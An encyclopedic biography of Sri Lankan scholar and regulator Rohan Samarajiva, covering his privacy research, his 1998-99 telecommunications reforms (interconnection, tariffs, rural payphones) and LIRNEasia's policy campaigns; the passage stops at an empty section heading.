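# Rohan Samarajiva: telecommunications regulator, scholar and founding chair of LIRNEasia

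## Who is Rohan Samarajiva, and what did he study before he became a regulator?

Rohan Samarajiva (born 1954) is a Sri Lankan scholar of communication policy. He headed his country's telecommunications regulator in 1998 and 1999, when private companies had just begun to compete with the former state monopoly for ordinary telephone lines. In 2004 he founded LIRNEasia, a Colombo research organisation that works on digital and infrastructure policy across Asia, and he ran it for its first eight years. LIRNEasia's *Board Archive* still listed him as chair in November 2026. Before he became a regulator, he spent a decade at an American university, writing mainly about privacy on telephone networks and the reform of telephone monopolies.

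### State monopolies and their regulators

Until late in the twentieth century, governments provided telephone service in most countries outside North America. A single department, often the post office, made the policy, set the rules and ran the network. Samarajiva wrote in *The Role of Competition in Institutional Reform of Telecommunications* (2000) that, outside Scandinavia and Australia, none of these state monopolies served the whole population before reform began.

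From the 1980s on, governments started to let private companies into the telephone business. The old monopoly, whether the state keeps it or sells it, is usually called the incumbent. It starts with all the customers and nearly all the wires, so a newcomer has very little to sell if its subscribers cannot call the incumbent's. Somebody has to set the terms on which the two networks connect, and a ministry that owns the incumbent is a bad choice. Investors also worried that a government might seize or cripple a network once they had paid to build it.

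The common answer was a separate regulator, an agency that carries out the government's policy, enforces licences and rules on disputes. According to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for the sector, the world had ten such agencies before 1990 and more than 84 by 1999, with most of the new ones in developing countries. These figures probably overstate the trend. Samarajiva noted that the union did not define "independent", and that the count would be considerably smaller if it included only agencies safe from direct government interference.

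Sri Lanka had few telephones when Samarajiva started in telecommunications in the 1980s. In a speech that appears in ICTA's *Prof. Rohan Samarajiva awarded SLT Zero One lifetime achievement award* (2018), he recalled that the country had 61,500 exchange lines and 82,000 telephones. The regulator's later statistics make this plausible, since they put teledensity, the number of telephone lines per 100 people, at 0.73 in 1991. Exporters needed telephones after the government opened the economy in 1977, but the Department of Posts and Telecommunications could not keep up with demand. People often had to bribe one of the monopoly's employees to get a line.

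### Law, journalism and a doctorate

Samarajiva trained first as a lawyer. Most of the dates come from his CV, LIRNEasia's *Rohan Samarajiva*, which he revised in January 2026. In 1976, at Sri Lanka Law College in Colombo, he won the first scholarship in the attorneys' preliminary examination and prizes in Roman and criminal law. His old school, Thurstan College, says he edited Law College's law review in 1978 and debated in both Sinhala and English. It also says he was admitted to the University of Peradeniya, though his CV lists no degree from there.

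He became an attorney of the Supreme Court in 1979, but the CV lists no legal practice. For 1978-79, it lists work as assistant news editor and lobby correspondent at the state broadcaster, the Sri Lanka Broadcasting Corporation, and as a relief interpreter in Parliament.

He then moved to Canada and studied communication at Simon Fraser University in British Columbia. He received a master's degree in 1982, completed his doctorate in 1985 and formally received it in 1986. His thesis, *Property Rights and Information Markets* (1985), which spells his surname Samarajiwa, is about policy towards news agencies and online databases, both of which sell information that buyers can easily copy. Its title page and a CV written four decades later give the same years for his admission as an attorney and his master's degree. He returned to the ownership of information in a 1993 chapter on Canada's 1988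 copyright amendments and its free trade agreement with the United States.

He returned to Sri Lanka in 1985-86 as a research associate of the Institute of Fundamental Studies and the Arthur C. Clarke Centre for Modern Technologies. Ohio State University hired him in 1987. According to his full CV, he was an assistant professor there until 1993 and then an associate professor until 2000, and these years include the time he spent running the regulator in Colombo. Short biographies, including LIRNEasia's *Rohan Samarajiva, PhD*, describe him as an associate professor for the whole period. He seems to have been a popular teacher, since students in his department voted him faculty member of the year three times. He also led the communication technology policy section of the International Association for Media and Communication Research from 1994 to 1998.

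### Privacy on the telephone network

A telephone company cannot bill for a call without keeping a record of it. If a woman rings a clinic at nine in the evening and then rings her sister, the company's computers store both numbers and the time and length of each call, even though nobody listens in. A few months of these records would reveal a good deal about her health, family and habits. Records that a network produces as a by-product of use are called transaction-generated information. An encyclopedia entry, *Transaction-Generated Information and Data Mining*, traces the idea to David Burnham, who wrote in 1983 of "transactional information" that came from tracking people's dealings with computer systems.

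Samarajiva began working on transaction-generated information (TGI) early. In 1992, with Robert Burns and Roopali Mukherjee, he wrote parts of a report on customer records for the National Regulatory Research Institute, an American centre for the study of utility regulation. The report covered all utilities, including electricity. Twenty years later, he recalled it in a post in LIRNEasia's *TGI Archives*, when European officials warned about smart meters, which can show what people do inside their homes. He also complained that the less informative phrase "big data" had replaced the older term.

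The report dealt with both privacy and competition, which are related. A monopoly's records of who calls whom, and how often, can expose a household's private life. The monopoly can also use them to identify the customers a rival would most like to win, which helps it protect its position.

Samarajiva then published three works on privacy: "Privacy in electronic public space" (1994), "Surveillance by design: Public networks and the control of consumption" (1996) and "Interactivity as though privacy mattered" (1997). The last was a chapter in *Technology and Privacy*, an MIT Press collection to which the legal scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger also contributed. According to a post in LIRNEasia's *privacy Archives*, he and Samarajiva had argued about privacy since the early 1990s.

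*Consumer Protection in the Decentralized Network* (1994), a working paper for a telecommunications institute at Columbia University, explains at length what Samarajiva meant by "electronic public space." Building on work with his co-author P. Shields and on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, he proposed thinking of a telephone network as a place rather than, as people usually do, a set of pipes. Someone who picks up the phone, much like someone who steps into the street, can approach a great many people and be approached by any of them, and a wrong number is like bumping into a stranger. In practice, most people look for someone they already know and withdraw with that person into a private conversation, whose limits the two negotiate.

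Samarajiva argued that two people on a telephone network share a space as soon as one believes the other could be there, and that the space ends when the caller discovers otherwise. This was his reply to the objection that people on a network are not present to each other. Some are out in a boat or at lunch, and he conceded that a few may be dead. A public square is similar, because nobody enters it with a guarantee of meeting a particular person.

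If that is right, existing rules for streets, homes and prisons can guide the rules for networks. The paper distinguishes the "space", which is the relation between the people, from the "environment", which is the walls and doors or, on a network, the technical design. Whoever controls the environment has power over what people can do in it. A telephone network operator's power can be finer and more continuous than an architect's, because the operator can change prices and features while people are using the network.

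Caller ID was controversial at the time. The service shows the person who answers one item of transaction-generated information, the number of the calling line. Samarajiva pointed out that, despite its name, it identifies a household or a location, not a caller. Policy analysts had become used to treating the household as a single consumer, perhaps, he suggested, because they themselves "did not occupy subordinate positions within households". Women's groups who intervened in the regulatory hearings recognised that this was a mistake. They described abusive husbands who unplugged the telephone and took it to work, and warned that number displays and call-return services would let such a man check who had been calling his wife.

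He applied the same reasoning wherever someone stands between a person and the network. Only people who live alone with their own line reach it directly; the rest go through a family, a payphone owner, a landlord or an employer. He wanted protection to depend on how easily a person could leave, so a hospital patient or a student required to live in a university dormitory would have a stronger claim to safeguards than a guest who could choose among several airport hotels. He thought a complete ban on network access for prisoners might count as cruel punishment if long solitary confinement does. He was also willing to see obscene callers lose their telephone privileges, but admitted that enforcement and civil liberties would need careful thought.

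This approach helps a regulator see neglected problems, such as those of the women's shelters, but does less to settle them. Samarajiva compared a parent who wants to block a teenager's calls with a parent who locks the front door at night, then asked readers to put an abusive husband in the parent's place and his wife in the child's. The lock is the same in both cases, and he left this as a challenge to policymakers without answering it. The paper is purely conceptual, with no data on how callers behave. For simplicity, it assumes that customers with a direct line already have adequate protection, which he said was far from true.

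He later left the field for more than ten years. When he returned in 2013, LIRNEasia was already working on mobile-phone data of its own, and he thought the old reliance on notice and consent didn't suit what companies were doing.

### Studies of telephone reform

Samarajiva kept working on Sri Lanka from Ohio. In August and September 1989 he was in Sri Lanka doing a study for Canada's International Development Research Centre, which later funded LIRNEasia. The result, *IDRC Information Science Projects and Priorities in Sri Lanka* (Samarajiva and Mendis, 1989), was a countrywide assessment, and he wrote most of it. He then wrote more broadly about poorer countries, including two pieces with Shields in 1990 and an article in a Malaysian journal, *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Telecommunication Policy in the Third World* (1991). He was also learning about American regulation, and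 in 1993 he co-wrote a report on the regional telephone holding companies, their dealings with their own affiliates and the options open to regulators.

He published his main studies of Sri Lankan telecommunications reform in 1993, in the *Asian Journal of Communication*, and in 1997, as a book chapter. They describe a reform that did not go as planned. The government separated telephones from the post in 1980. It then planned to sell part of the incumbent operator to a foreign partner and, at the same time, introduce a law setting up licensing and a regulator. Violent union opposition forced it to drop the sale in 1988-89, a time of serious civil unrest, but it still passed the law in 1991. The telephone department became a state-owned corporation, and a new official, the Director General of Telecommunications, took over regulation on the model of Britain's regulator, OFTEL.

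Ministers were cautious about competition after that and allowed it only in mobile telephones, paging and data, where the unions had less to fear. By 1995 four mobile companies were competing hard. According to the 1997 study, stated policy on the number of licences kept changing, but no company received a formal guarantee of its place in the market during these years. Without such guarantees, the government remained free to license more competitors. The incumbent's network grew by about 15 per cent a year between 1992 and 1995, but this did little to shorten the waiting list.

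The first regulator was an ordinary government department that could not pay for qualified staff, so many provisions of the 1991 law lay unused and most licence conditions went unenforced. People who had helped to set it up told Samarajiva that the government had seriously considered giving it more money and autonomy, but that opponents in the ministry and the cabinet had blocked the idea. He suspected mixed motives, including jealousy over the salaries its staff might earn. A 1996 amendment replaced the department with a commission that could collect licence fees and spend them on its own work.

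In a 1997 study with L. Pérez Chavolla, Samarajiva examined Mexico, where the government had put privatisation first. Before the sale, it let the incumbent have a countrywide network that could have served as the base for a competitor. Finance ministries tend to do this because a company without serious rivals sells for more. In Sri Lanka, by contrast, unions had unintentionally forced competition to come first, and by 2000 Samarajiva was arguing that this was the right order. One country's unplanned experience is weak evidence for a general rule, and he was no longer an outside observer when he proposed it. He had studied the first phase of Sri Lanka's reform as an academic and had joined the second as Director General in 1998.

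### *New Media and Society*

The move to Colombo led him to resign as chair-elect of the International Communication Association's technology division, but he remained involved in *New Media and Society*, a new journal he founded with other communication scholars. LIRNEasia's copy of his CV lists him on the editorial board as founding co-editor from 1997 but gives 1998 as the founding year. The first issue came out in April 1999, while he was running the regulator, and included an opening editorial he signed with N. Jankowski, S. Jones and R. Silverstone.

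## What did he do as Sri Lanka's telecommunications regulator in 1998-99?

Samarajiva took over the Telecommunications Regulatory Commission (TRC) at the start of 1998. According to Ohio State University's *Professor Takes Telecommunications Post in Sri Lanka* (1998), he was to serve for 18 months. The incumbent operator, Sri Lanka Telecom, had been under Japanese management since August 1997 and faced two new competitors for ordinary telephone lines.

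In *Norman Gunawardene* (The Sunday Times, 2008), a tribute to a former colleague, Samarajiva explained why the minister, Mangala Samaraweera, and the commission's chairman had wanted an outsider. He wrote that a monopoly ends up employing nearly everyone in the country who understands its business, and that a regulator chosen from among them will probably bring the monopoly's habits with him. So they invited Samarajiva, who was teaching the subject as a professor in the United States, and gave the part-time seats on the commission to people who had made their names elsewhere. Gunawardene had run Aitken Spence, a conglomerate known for its hotels. He sat on the panels that hired the first officials, and Samarajiva admitted that hiring was not one of his own strengths.

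### The commission and the sale to NTT

The *Sri Lanka Telecommunications (Amendment) Act, No. 27 of 1996* replaced the weak department of 1991 with the commission, whose five members decided by majority vote. The top civil servant of the telecommunications ministry chaired the commission, which could not form a quorum without the chairman. The Director General ran it from day to day, and the other three members were part-time and came from law, finance and management. The minister appointed the Director General and could remove him, and the Act set out no grounds for removal.

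The minister had some say over the incumbent too, since the Treasury consulted him when it chose the government's directors. In December 1998 the Treasury removed the incumbent's chairman, Hemasiri Fernando. In *Hemasiri Fernando v. Hon. Mangala Samaraweera* (Sri Lanka Law Reports, 1999), Fernando alleged that the minister had favoured the new competitors and engineered his removal, which the minister denied. The Supreme Court found the removal arbitrary because nobody had given a reason for it. It made no finding on the alleged favouritism.

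The competitors were Suntel and Lanka Bell. The government had licensed them in 1996 to connect homes and offices by radio (wireless local loop), and had promised to keep other wireless companies out of their market for some years. They were still small. *Case study of the impact of the changing international telecommunications environment* (Milne, Wirzenius and colleagues, 1998) gives them a combined 26,000 lines at the end of 1997, against the incumbent's 327,000. The incumbent's waiting list was about a third as long as its list of customers. About 70 per cent of the country's fixed lines were in the Western Province, around Colombo, where only about a quarter of the people lived.

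In August 1997 the government had sold 35 per cent of the incumbent to NTT, Japan's former monopoly, for US$225 million, and hired NTT to manage the company for five years. It promised NTT that before August 2002 it would not license any more companies to run wires to customers or issue any other licence for international telephone service. It also promised to let the incumbent raise its charges enough to increase domestic revenue by at least 148 per cent over five years. Jayasuriya and Knight-John (2002), in *Sri Lanka's Telecommunications Industry*, give the yearly increases as 25, 25, 20, 15 and 15 per cent, which compound to 148 per cent.

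Contracts had therefore already set much of Samarajiva's policy when he began. The promise on international service was also badly drafted. The incumbent read it as granting a complete monopoly, while several data companies said that their older licences let them carry international calls.

### Interconnection

Interconnection means the technical and financial terms on which telephone companies exchange calls. The terms the incumbent had imposed on the mobile companies show how much money is at stake.

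At the 1997 peak rates that Milne and colleagues list, the incumbent charged its own customers Rs 3.50 for a three-minute local call. When a mobile subscriber in Colombo made a call of the same length to a nearby fixed line, it charged the mobile company the long-distance rate, Rs 8.20. The incumbent paid mobile companies nothing for delivering calls from its fixed lines to their subscribers. The mobile companies also paid the full retail price for international calls. They could connect to the incumbent's network at only one place, and they bore the whole cost of the link, including the use of the incumbent's switch.

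The commission changed most of this in June 1999. It cut the mobile companies' call-delivery charges to the much lower level it had already set for the wireless companies. It also removed the mobile companies' heavy charges for links and gave them 20 per cent off international calls.

Samarajiva's commission left to a public hearing the question of whether the incumbent should pay for the calls it sent to mobile phones. Because it did not pay, mobile companies charged their own subscribers for incoming calls, and they complained that people kept their phones switched off to avoid the charge. The fixed-line companies replied that a change would burden their customers, who they said were mostly poorer, though Jayasuriya and Knight-John saw little evidence for this. The commission did not settle the matter. Knight-John (2011) recounts in her doctoral thesis, *Privatisation, Competition and Regulatory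 Governance*, that a later commission decided in favour of the change in 2004, but its chairman reversed the decision hours before the announcement. In 2008 a price war led the mobile companies to make incoming calls free anyway.

The dispute over fixed lines was more bitter. Under interim terms from 1996, each company kept whatever it charged its own customers for domestic calls. The wireless companies received nothing for delivering calls from abroad, while American carriers paid the incumbent about a dollar a minute for incoming calls. This was a serious loss for the wireless companies because far more international calls came into Sri Lanka than went out.

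Samarajiva first tried mediation. When that failed, the commission imposed new terms in November 1998. The companies would pay each other for domestic calls, up to Rs 1.50 a minute at peak times. The wireless companies would keep 20 per cent of what they charged for outgoing international calls, and the incumbent would pay them Rs 9.50 (about 12 US cents) a minute for incoming ones.

Sri Lanka Telecom, the incumbent, put its case to the International Telecommunication Union in *Interconnection* (2000). It argued that a wireless company does the same work to deliver a call from Kandy as one from London, and so should not earn six times as much for the call from London. The paper quoted Jerry Hausman, an economist at MIT, who called the difference a new subsidy from the incumbent to its rivals. Sri Lanka Telecom also objected that the mediators had taken their prices from Canada and Hong Kong,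 which had 55 to 62 telephones per 100 people when Sri Lanka had four. It said a poor country needed the profits from international calls to extend its network into rural areas.

Hausman makes a good point, and the Rs 9.50 fee is hard to defend as the cost of delivering a call. It makes more sense as a share of the incumbent's profit from its hold on international calls. The rural argument is weaker. Going by a figure of Samarajiva's that Jayasuriya and Knight-John cite, the fee was less than a fifth of what the incumbent received from foreign carriers. The incumbent also had no legally binding duty to serve rural areas, and at the end of 1998 it still had more lines in service in metropolitan Colombo than in the rest of the country.

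The incumbent challenged the ruling in the Court of Appeal, arguing that the commission had no power to impose a subsidy. It failed to get the ruling suspended but, according to Jayasuriya and Knight-John, kept to the old terms for a time while its rivals followed the new ones. Later it agreed to comply until the court decided. Meanwhile, the wireless companies accused it of blocking their calls and obtained restraining orders. They also began to help data companies bring in international calls that bypassed the incumbent's exchange, which reduced the revenue it had gone to court to protect. By 2001 the incumbent was paying the wireless companies more than Rs 17 a minute to block that traffic, nearly twice the fee it had challenged.

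That last figure comes from a chapter Samarajiva wrote with Anupama Dokeniya for Mahan and Melody's *Stimulating Investment in Network Development* (2005). It gives his own ratings of Sri Lankan regulation, period by period. For 1997-99, which includes his term, he rated interconnection "satisfactory" for mobile companies and "unsatisfactory" for fixed ones.

### Higher charges and better service

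Tariff rebalancing means raising domestic telephone charges towards cost after profits on international calls have long kept them low. In Sri Lanka, line rental had stayed at Rs 960 a year, about US$16, since at least 1990. The profits that kept it low were also at risk, because the American regulator wanted its carriers to pay Sri Lanka no more than 23 cents a minute by 2002.

The commission approved the first two increases in March 1998 and April 1999. Each was meant to raise the incumbent's domestic revenue by 25 per cent, and together they doubled the rental. To soften the effect, the commission created cheaper tariffs for low and moderate users. Samarajiva reported that the third of customers who used the telephone least paid less than $6 a month for rental and domestic calls, and the middle third paid between $6 and $15. The commission also let people pay the connection charge, about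 $200 in Greater Colombo and up to $1,000 elsewhere, in instalments.

These were still large sums in a country where, by Jayasuriya and Knight-John's figures, about a fifth of the population lived on less than $12.60 a month. The two researchers had no doubt that rebalancing left most customers worse off, since few had lines that could dial abroad and so gain from cheaper international calls. No one could tell whether the increases matched the cost of the service, because the incumbent had no reliable cost accounts. In 2005 Samarajiva rated the regulation of fixed-line tariffs in these years "excellent", judging it as an investor would, by whether the government had kept its promises.

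The law had allowed public hearings since 1991, but the regulator held its first in 1998, on telephone bills. As a result, the incumbent introduced itemised bills in 2000. From May 1998 the incumbent had to compensate customers for slow repairs, and in 1999 the regulator also ordered it to compensate people who had waited too long for a connection. The 1999 order seems to be the case described in the 2005 chapter, in which the incumbent broke a condition of its licence and paid subscribers about $1 million.

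In its 2000 paper, Sri Lanka Telecom, the incumbent, criticised the commission's work on service quality rules. It complained that the foreign consultant drafting them, a lawyer with no technical training, had wanted it to repair 90 per cent of faults within a day, when companies in his own rich country managed less than 80 per cent.

Samarajiva relied heavily on consultants and training. The commission used a World Bank loan to spend ten times as much on them in 1998 as in the year before. It needed the help because many of its staff were new and others had come from the incumbent operator.

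### Payphones in the villages

Competition tends to start where customers are rich and close together. Universal access means bringing service to the people and places the market leaves out. The government had pursued this by paying the incumbent to connect remote post offices, at about $4,000 each in 1999. The commission proposed letting every fixed and mobile company bid for this work. The ministry agreed to the proposal but did not carry it out.

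The commission had more success with a rural payphone subsidy that it could fund from its own licence fees. In 1998 Sri Lanka had 0.2 payphones for every 1,000 people, while the average for lower-middle-income countries was 1.57. Any company that installed a rural payphone could claim about $750 towards the cost. The subsidy would end once each of the 25 districts had 100 phones. No company could claim for more than 25 phones in one district, so reaching 100 with subsidised phones alone would take at least four companies.

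This limited the cost from the start. At $750 each, 2,500 phones (100 in each of 25 districts) would cost just under $1.9 million. At the incumbent's price, the same money would have connected about 470 post offices, which close in the evening.

Even so, the scheme was modest. In a country of 19 million, 2,500 payphones would add only 0.13 per 1,000 people, still leaving Sri Lanka far behind similar countries. The commission made the first payments in late 1999.

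### How much of the growth was his doing?

The number of fixed lines per 100 people rose from 0.73 in 1991 to 3.55 at the end of 1999, and more than half of that increase came in the last two years. The incumbent's network grew by 14.68 per cent a year between 1992 and 1995 and by 31.97 per cent a year from 1995 to 1999, which shortened the time it would take to double from about five years to two and a half.

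Much of this happened before Samarajiva arrived. Milne and colleagues put the incumbent's growth at 24.5 per cent in 1996 and 27.7 per cent in 1997. If their count of lines for 1997 is right, Samarajiva's four-year average implies growth of about 38 per cent a year in 1998 and 1999, so growth sped up again during his term. But the incumbent, under its new NTT managers, had announced in December 1997, before he took office, that it would add 300,000 connections within two years. Jayasuriya and Knight-John list the rise in new connections, from about 72,000 in 1997 to 143,000 in 1998, among the gains that came with privatisation.

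Samarajiva attributed the change to competition rather than to his own office. He pointed out that the incumbent had doubled its yearly connections in 1996, well before NTT came in. The new companies installed only 527 lines that year, so the incumbent must have been reacting to the threat of competition rather than to a loss of customers. A consultant similarly told Knight-John that the incumbent had been "sitting quite comfortably" until the government announced the new licences, and that it then streamlined its management and connected people who had been waiting for years.

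Some of the lines connected in 1996 may instead have come from money spent before any competitor was licensed. In 1993 the government set up a company to install 150,000 lines, and the incumbent's investment more than doubled in 1994. New exchanges and cables take time to produce working telephones. Samarajiva regarded the 1993 company as a failure, but the yearly totals do not separate its effect from that of the new licences.

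### Two articles on what regulators need

He set out his conclusions in *The Role of Competition in Institutional Reform of Telecommunications*, published in 2000 while he held a post at Delft. Governments usually reform telecommunications by reorganising or selling the incumbent, admitting competitors, and creating a regulator. Samarajiva argued that competition matters most because it helps the other two reforms succeed. It forces the incumbent to improve and gives the regulator allies.

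The second point came out of his experience in office. A new regulator has poorly paid staff, little expertise and an uncertain relationship with the government, while many people benefit from the old arrangements. Rival companies will lose money if the monopoly returns, so they argue against it at hearings and in court. They will also sue a regulator who acts arbitrarily, and he thought such lawsuits could improve an agency as much as better management. He wrote that competitors were the best hope for Sri Lanka's reforms in 2000, because the Finance Ministry was putting intense pressure on the commission to help it sell more of the incumbent's shares at a high price.

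This is also why he wanted competition before privatisation. The commission had found it hard to make the incumbent obey once it had NTT's backing, and he doubted that anyone could have brought in competitors or strengthened the regulator after 1997. He thought the ministry had given too much weight to the sale price. The $225 million from NTT was less than the total foreign investment the sector had attracted, and the government also collected a tax of about 18 per cent on every telephone bill.

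He conceded that China and South Korea had built networks quickly through monopolies, though he suspected that their service and prices would look worse on closer inspection. The timing of Sri Lanka's reforms is a stronger objection to his argument. The government licensed the wireless companies in early 1996, strengthened the regulator the same year and sold the shares in August 1997. Because all three steps took place within about 18 months, their order may have mattered less than he thought.

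In a companion article of the same year, *Establishing the Legitimacy of New Regulatory Agencies*, he argued that regulators needed room to use their judgement because technology was changing too fast for detailed rules. They could keep that freedom, he believed, only if the public and the companies accepted their right to decide. He recommended open procedures, fair hearings, safeguards against corruption and good communication with everyone affected.

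Samarajiva saw India as a warning. Its regulator was professional and active, but the government split it into two bodies in early 2000, less than three years after creating it. Samarajiva thought the regulator had lost the support of the press, and then of the government, because it seemed to care mainly about competition and did too little that ordinary people would notice. He argued that a new agency should take on popular causes early, such as rural service and protecting customers, because it would need the goodwill later. The billing hearing, the compensation orders and the payphones all fit this advice. They had practical value, but he plainly also saw them as a way to build support for less popular work such as interconnection.

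### After he left

His term ended in 1999, and a former managing director of the incumbent became Director General the same year. In their 2005 chapter, Samarajiva and Dokeniya wrote that the appointment, and later decisions that seemed to favour the incumbent, damaged confidence in the commission. Investment in the sector fell from $301 million in 1999 to $171 million in 2000 and $85 million in 2002. They blamed poor regulation for the decline in fixed lines. Regulation probably played a part, since investment in mobile networks rose over the same years. But private investment in telecommunications was falling across the developing world, and the incumbent had lost much of its international income to companies that bypassed it.

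Jayasuriya and Knight-John agree that regulation entered a "new and more independent phase" in 1998, when the commission hired and trained new people and began to favour competition. They also describe growing resistance from inside the government after the sale to NTT. They explain this by arguing that politicians and officials can profit from selling a monopoly, and can keep profiting if they control the regulator that protects it. They say this is consistent with events in Sri Lanka but do not claim to have proved it. They took much of their evidence on these years from Samarajiva's own articles, which weakens their paper's support for his account.

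A less favourable assessment, *The effectiveness of the telecommunications regulatory regime* (Fernando, Alam and Coghill, 2006), found that the commission's interventions had been only partially successful for companies and customers, and that its independence, impartiality and competence were in dispute. The assessment covers the regulator's record since liberalisation, including under his successors.

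One consultant Knight-John interviewed called the commission a "white elephant" and said that regulators who wanted to keep their jobs could not go against the government. Most of the failures she documented date from after 1999. She concluded that competition had made the sector grow despite weak regulation, which is close to what Samarajiva had argued in 2000. She was a research fellow at LIRNEasia, which he founded, but her interviews give the argument some support beyond his own account.

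## Why did he found LIRNEasia, and what has it done?

After his term as regulator, Samarajiva was visiting professor of the economics of infrastructures at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands from 2000 to 2003. According to a post in LIRNEasia's *Rohan Samarajiva Archives*, he founded LIRNE.NET (Learning Initiatives on Reforms for Network Economies) in 2000 with William Melody, who taught in Denmark and London, and Knud-Erik Skouby. LIRNE.NET linked universities in Denmark, the Netherlands, South Africa and Britain that taught and studied telecommunications regulation, and Samarajiva directed its external programmes until 2007. In 2004 he set up LIRNEasia in Colombo, the only Asian member of LIRNE.NET listed on his CV.

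Donors were already interested in telecommunications regulation. A 2003 Harvard forum on technology and poverty had identified it as a field that needed work, and LIRNEasia's *2010 November* (2010) lists the organisation's own funding among the forum's results.

### What Asian regulators lacked

When LIRNEasia's office opened on 1 September 2004, Samarajiva complained that 380,000 Sri Lankans were waiting for a telephone, equal to 43 per cent of the number who had one at home (*LIRNEasia Office Opening*, 2004). He blamed the rules and gave the Wi-Fi in the room as an example. The equipment was cheap because the United States had let anyone use two bands of radio frequencies without a licence, and many small manufacturers had started making it. Sri Lankan law still required a licence for every device that emitted a radio signal, and LIRNEasia could use its Wi-Fi only because its internet providers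 had included it in their licences. Samarajiva did not sound hopeful about a draft law to fix this, which had been with the government's legal drafters since August 2003.

Later that month, in *What is LIRNEasia?* (2004), Samarajiva made the argument more bluntly: "Asia is held back by laws, policies, and regulation." This is a sweeping claim about a region that, as he said in the same speech, has little in common.

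A regulator with a year in the job replied on LIRNEasia's website that most regulators he knew had never learned the basic principles of their work, and that people often misused foreign examples. Some cited Chile's successful universal access scheme without looking at the local rules. Samarajiva answered that the L in LIRNEasia stood for learning, not training. He saw little point in telling people about their own country and preferred to teach principles and how they had worked or failed in similar places.

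Samarajiva wanted LIRNEasia to be "independent and respected for expertise by multiple sides and parties". He had just led a reform unit in a Sri Lankan ministry, where he said his team had worked as equals with the world's best consultants, and he wanted to build another such team in Colombo. He thought too many Sri Lankans did well in Australia or Canada but not at home. He also expected LIRNEasia to be more successful abroad than in Sri Lanka.

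Independence was hard to establish. That autumn a television report listed Samarajiva and the economist Harsha de Silva among advisers who had cost the country millions of dollars. It showed former prime minister Ranil Wickremesinghe and praised the "people friendly" policies of the alliance then in power.

### The organisation

LIRNEasia began with two full-time staff and an executive director, according to its *People Archive*. They shared a 15-by-20-foot room at the back of the Sri Lanka Institute of Development Administration's car park. LIRNEasia now has about 15 staff in Colombo and more than 30 outside researchers and consultants, which is close to the 2004 plan for a small core and a wider network.

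LIRNEasia is a non-profit company under Sri Lankan law. Samarajiva's CV puts its turnover at about US$1 million a year and lists Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), the Ford Foundation and the World Bank among its funders. Helani Galpaya, who was chief operating officer under Samarajiva, is now chief executive.

*Policy Influence in Crisis* (Galpaya, Hurulle and Gunawardana, 2023) describes how LIRNEasia works. LIRNEasia first studies how people use a service, usually through household surveys, and compares prices and rules with those of similar countries. It then takes the results to officials, company executives and the press, sometimes with the help of public relations firms. Staff keep appearing in public between decisions, so that officials and journalists know whom to call when the next decision comes up. In annual reviews, LIRNEasia rewards staff for using research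 to influence policy.

Timing matters a good deal, and IDRC gave LIRNEasia money it could use at short notice when a government was about to decide something.

### The 2007 tax on mobile phones

In 2007 the Sri Lankan government planned to triple a levy on mobile phone use, from 2.5 to 7.5 per cent of the bill, and to charge every connection a flat 50 rupees a month. Samarajiva attacked both measures in a NextBillion column, *Taxing Sri Lanka's Mobile Customers; Goose or Eggs?*, before Parliament voted on 6 September. He objected that the charges applied only to mobile phones and that the flat one would be hardest on people who spent least. He did not oppose all taxes on telephones, and recalled that he had once refused to ask the government to exempt the industry from a general sales tax.

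LIRNEasia could support this point because it had surveyed poor households about their spending on calls. It took the figures to the government, the opposition and the press during a short consultation by the finance ministry. LIRNEasia's *The case against punitive taxation of mobile users in Sri Lanka* (2007) estimated that mobile penetration in 2010 would be 64 per cent without the new taxes and 54.5 per cent with them, a difference of about two million people. It assumed that a price rise of 1 per cent cuts penetration by half a per cent, so prices would have to rise by about 30 per cent for a drop that large. The two taxes would have raised prices by that much for someone who spent 200 rupees a month, but by less for anyone who spent more, so the estimated loss was probably too high.

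On the day of the vote, the telecommunications minister, Rauf Hakeem, dropped the flat charge and raised the usage levy to 10 per cent instead. LIRNEasia's *Government retreats a litte on taxing BOP mobile users* (2007) reproduces a news report in which he said he had discussed the change with President Mahinda Rajapaksa the night before.

The change saved poor customers a lot compared with the original plan. Writing for Lanka Business Online, Samarajiva gave the example of a woman who bought a 100-rupee card every two weeks. Her taxes would rise from about 35 rupees a month to about 50. Under the original plan she would have paid about 95, if value added tax stayed at 15 per cent. Everyone who spent less than 2,000 rupees a month paid less than they would have under the original plan, and the average prepaid customer at one network spent 311. The levy had still quadrupled, and Samarajiva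 called the result "damage limitation".

In the debate, an opposition member, Kabir Hashim, asked the minister to remove the flat tax "as pointed out by Prof. Rohan Samarajiva, Dr. Harsha de Silva of LIRNEasia" and members of Hashim's own party. Daily FT's *Sri Lanka's ICT progress at risk* (2015), a column by LIRNEasia, quotes the speech from the parliamentary record. The speech shows that LIRNEasia's argument had reached Parliament, but because it came from the opposition, it is weaker evidence of what persuaded the president.

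The government later addressed the other complaint, that the levy singled out mobile phones, by announcing its extension to wireless home phones in November 2007 and to ordinary fixed lines a year later. When LIRNEasia urged the government to tax all phones equally and then remove the taxes quickly, a reader, Sanjana Hattotuwa, asked in LIRNEasia's *Good move but tax wireline too* (2007) how often a Sri Lankan government had ever removed a telephone tax. In 2011 the government replaced value added tax on telephone services with a turnover tax of 20 per cent, which later rose to 25.

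### Internet prices in Indonesia

A leased line is a dedicated high-capacity link that an internet provider rents from a telephone company. In 2005 Divakar Goswami and Onno Purbo, researchers working for LIRNEasia, found that high leased-line prices were the main reason Indonesian providers were building their own Wi-Fi networks. An Indonesian company charged $108,528 for a year's use of one international link. According to a news report reproduced by LIRNEasia (2005), a comparable link cost $36,868 in Denmark and $29,555 in India.

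The researchers presented the results in Jakarta in October 2005, and an Indonesian industry association, MASTEL, kept bringing them up. The regulator started its own study and went to India to check the prices there. LIRNEasia's *Indonesian Leased Line Prices to Fall by 50%* (2006) reports that by September 2006 the regulator was planning to cut prices by more than half. In 2008 the government forced the companies to lower their prices sharply.

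Rajat Kathuria, who assessed the case for LIRNEasia's work, asked several people in Indonesia whether the study had prompted the cut. He recalled in *Rajat Kathuria On Indonesia* (2009) that nobody disputed the study had made the regulator look at leased-line prices.

IDRC's *Pan Asia Networking (PAN) Prospectus Review 2006-2011* (2010) overstates one of the study's findings. It reports that LIRNEasia found costs 48 times higher in Indonesia than in India, but that ratio applied to only one kind of link. According to LIRNEasia (2005), costs were usually three to four times higher, which is still a large enough gap to support the case for cheaper lines.

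### What the outside evaluators found

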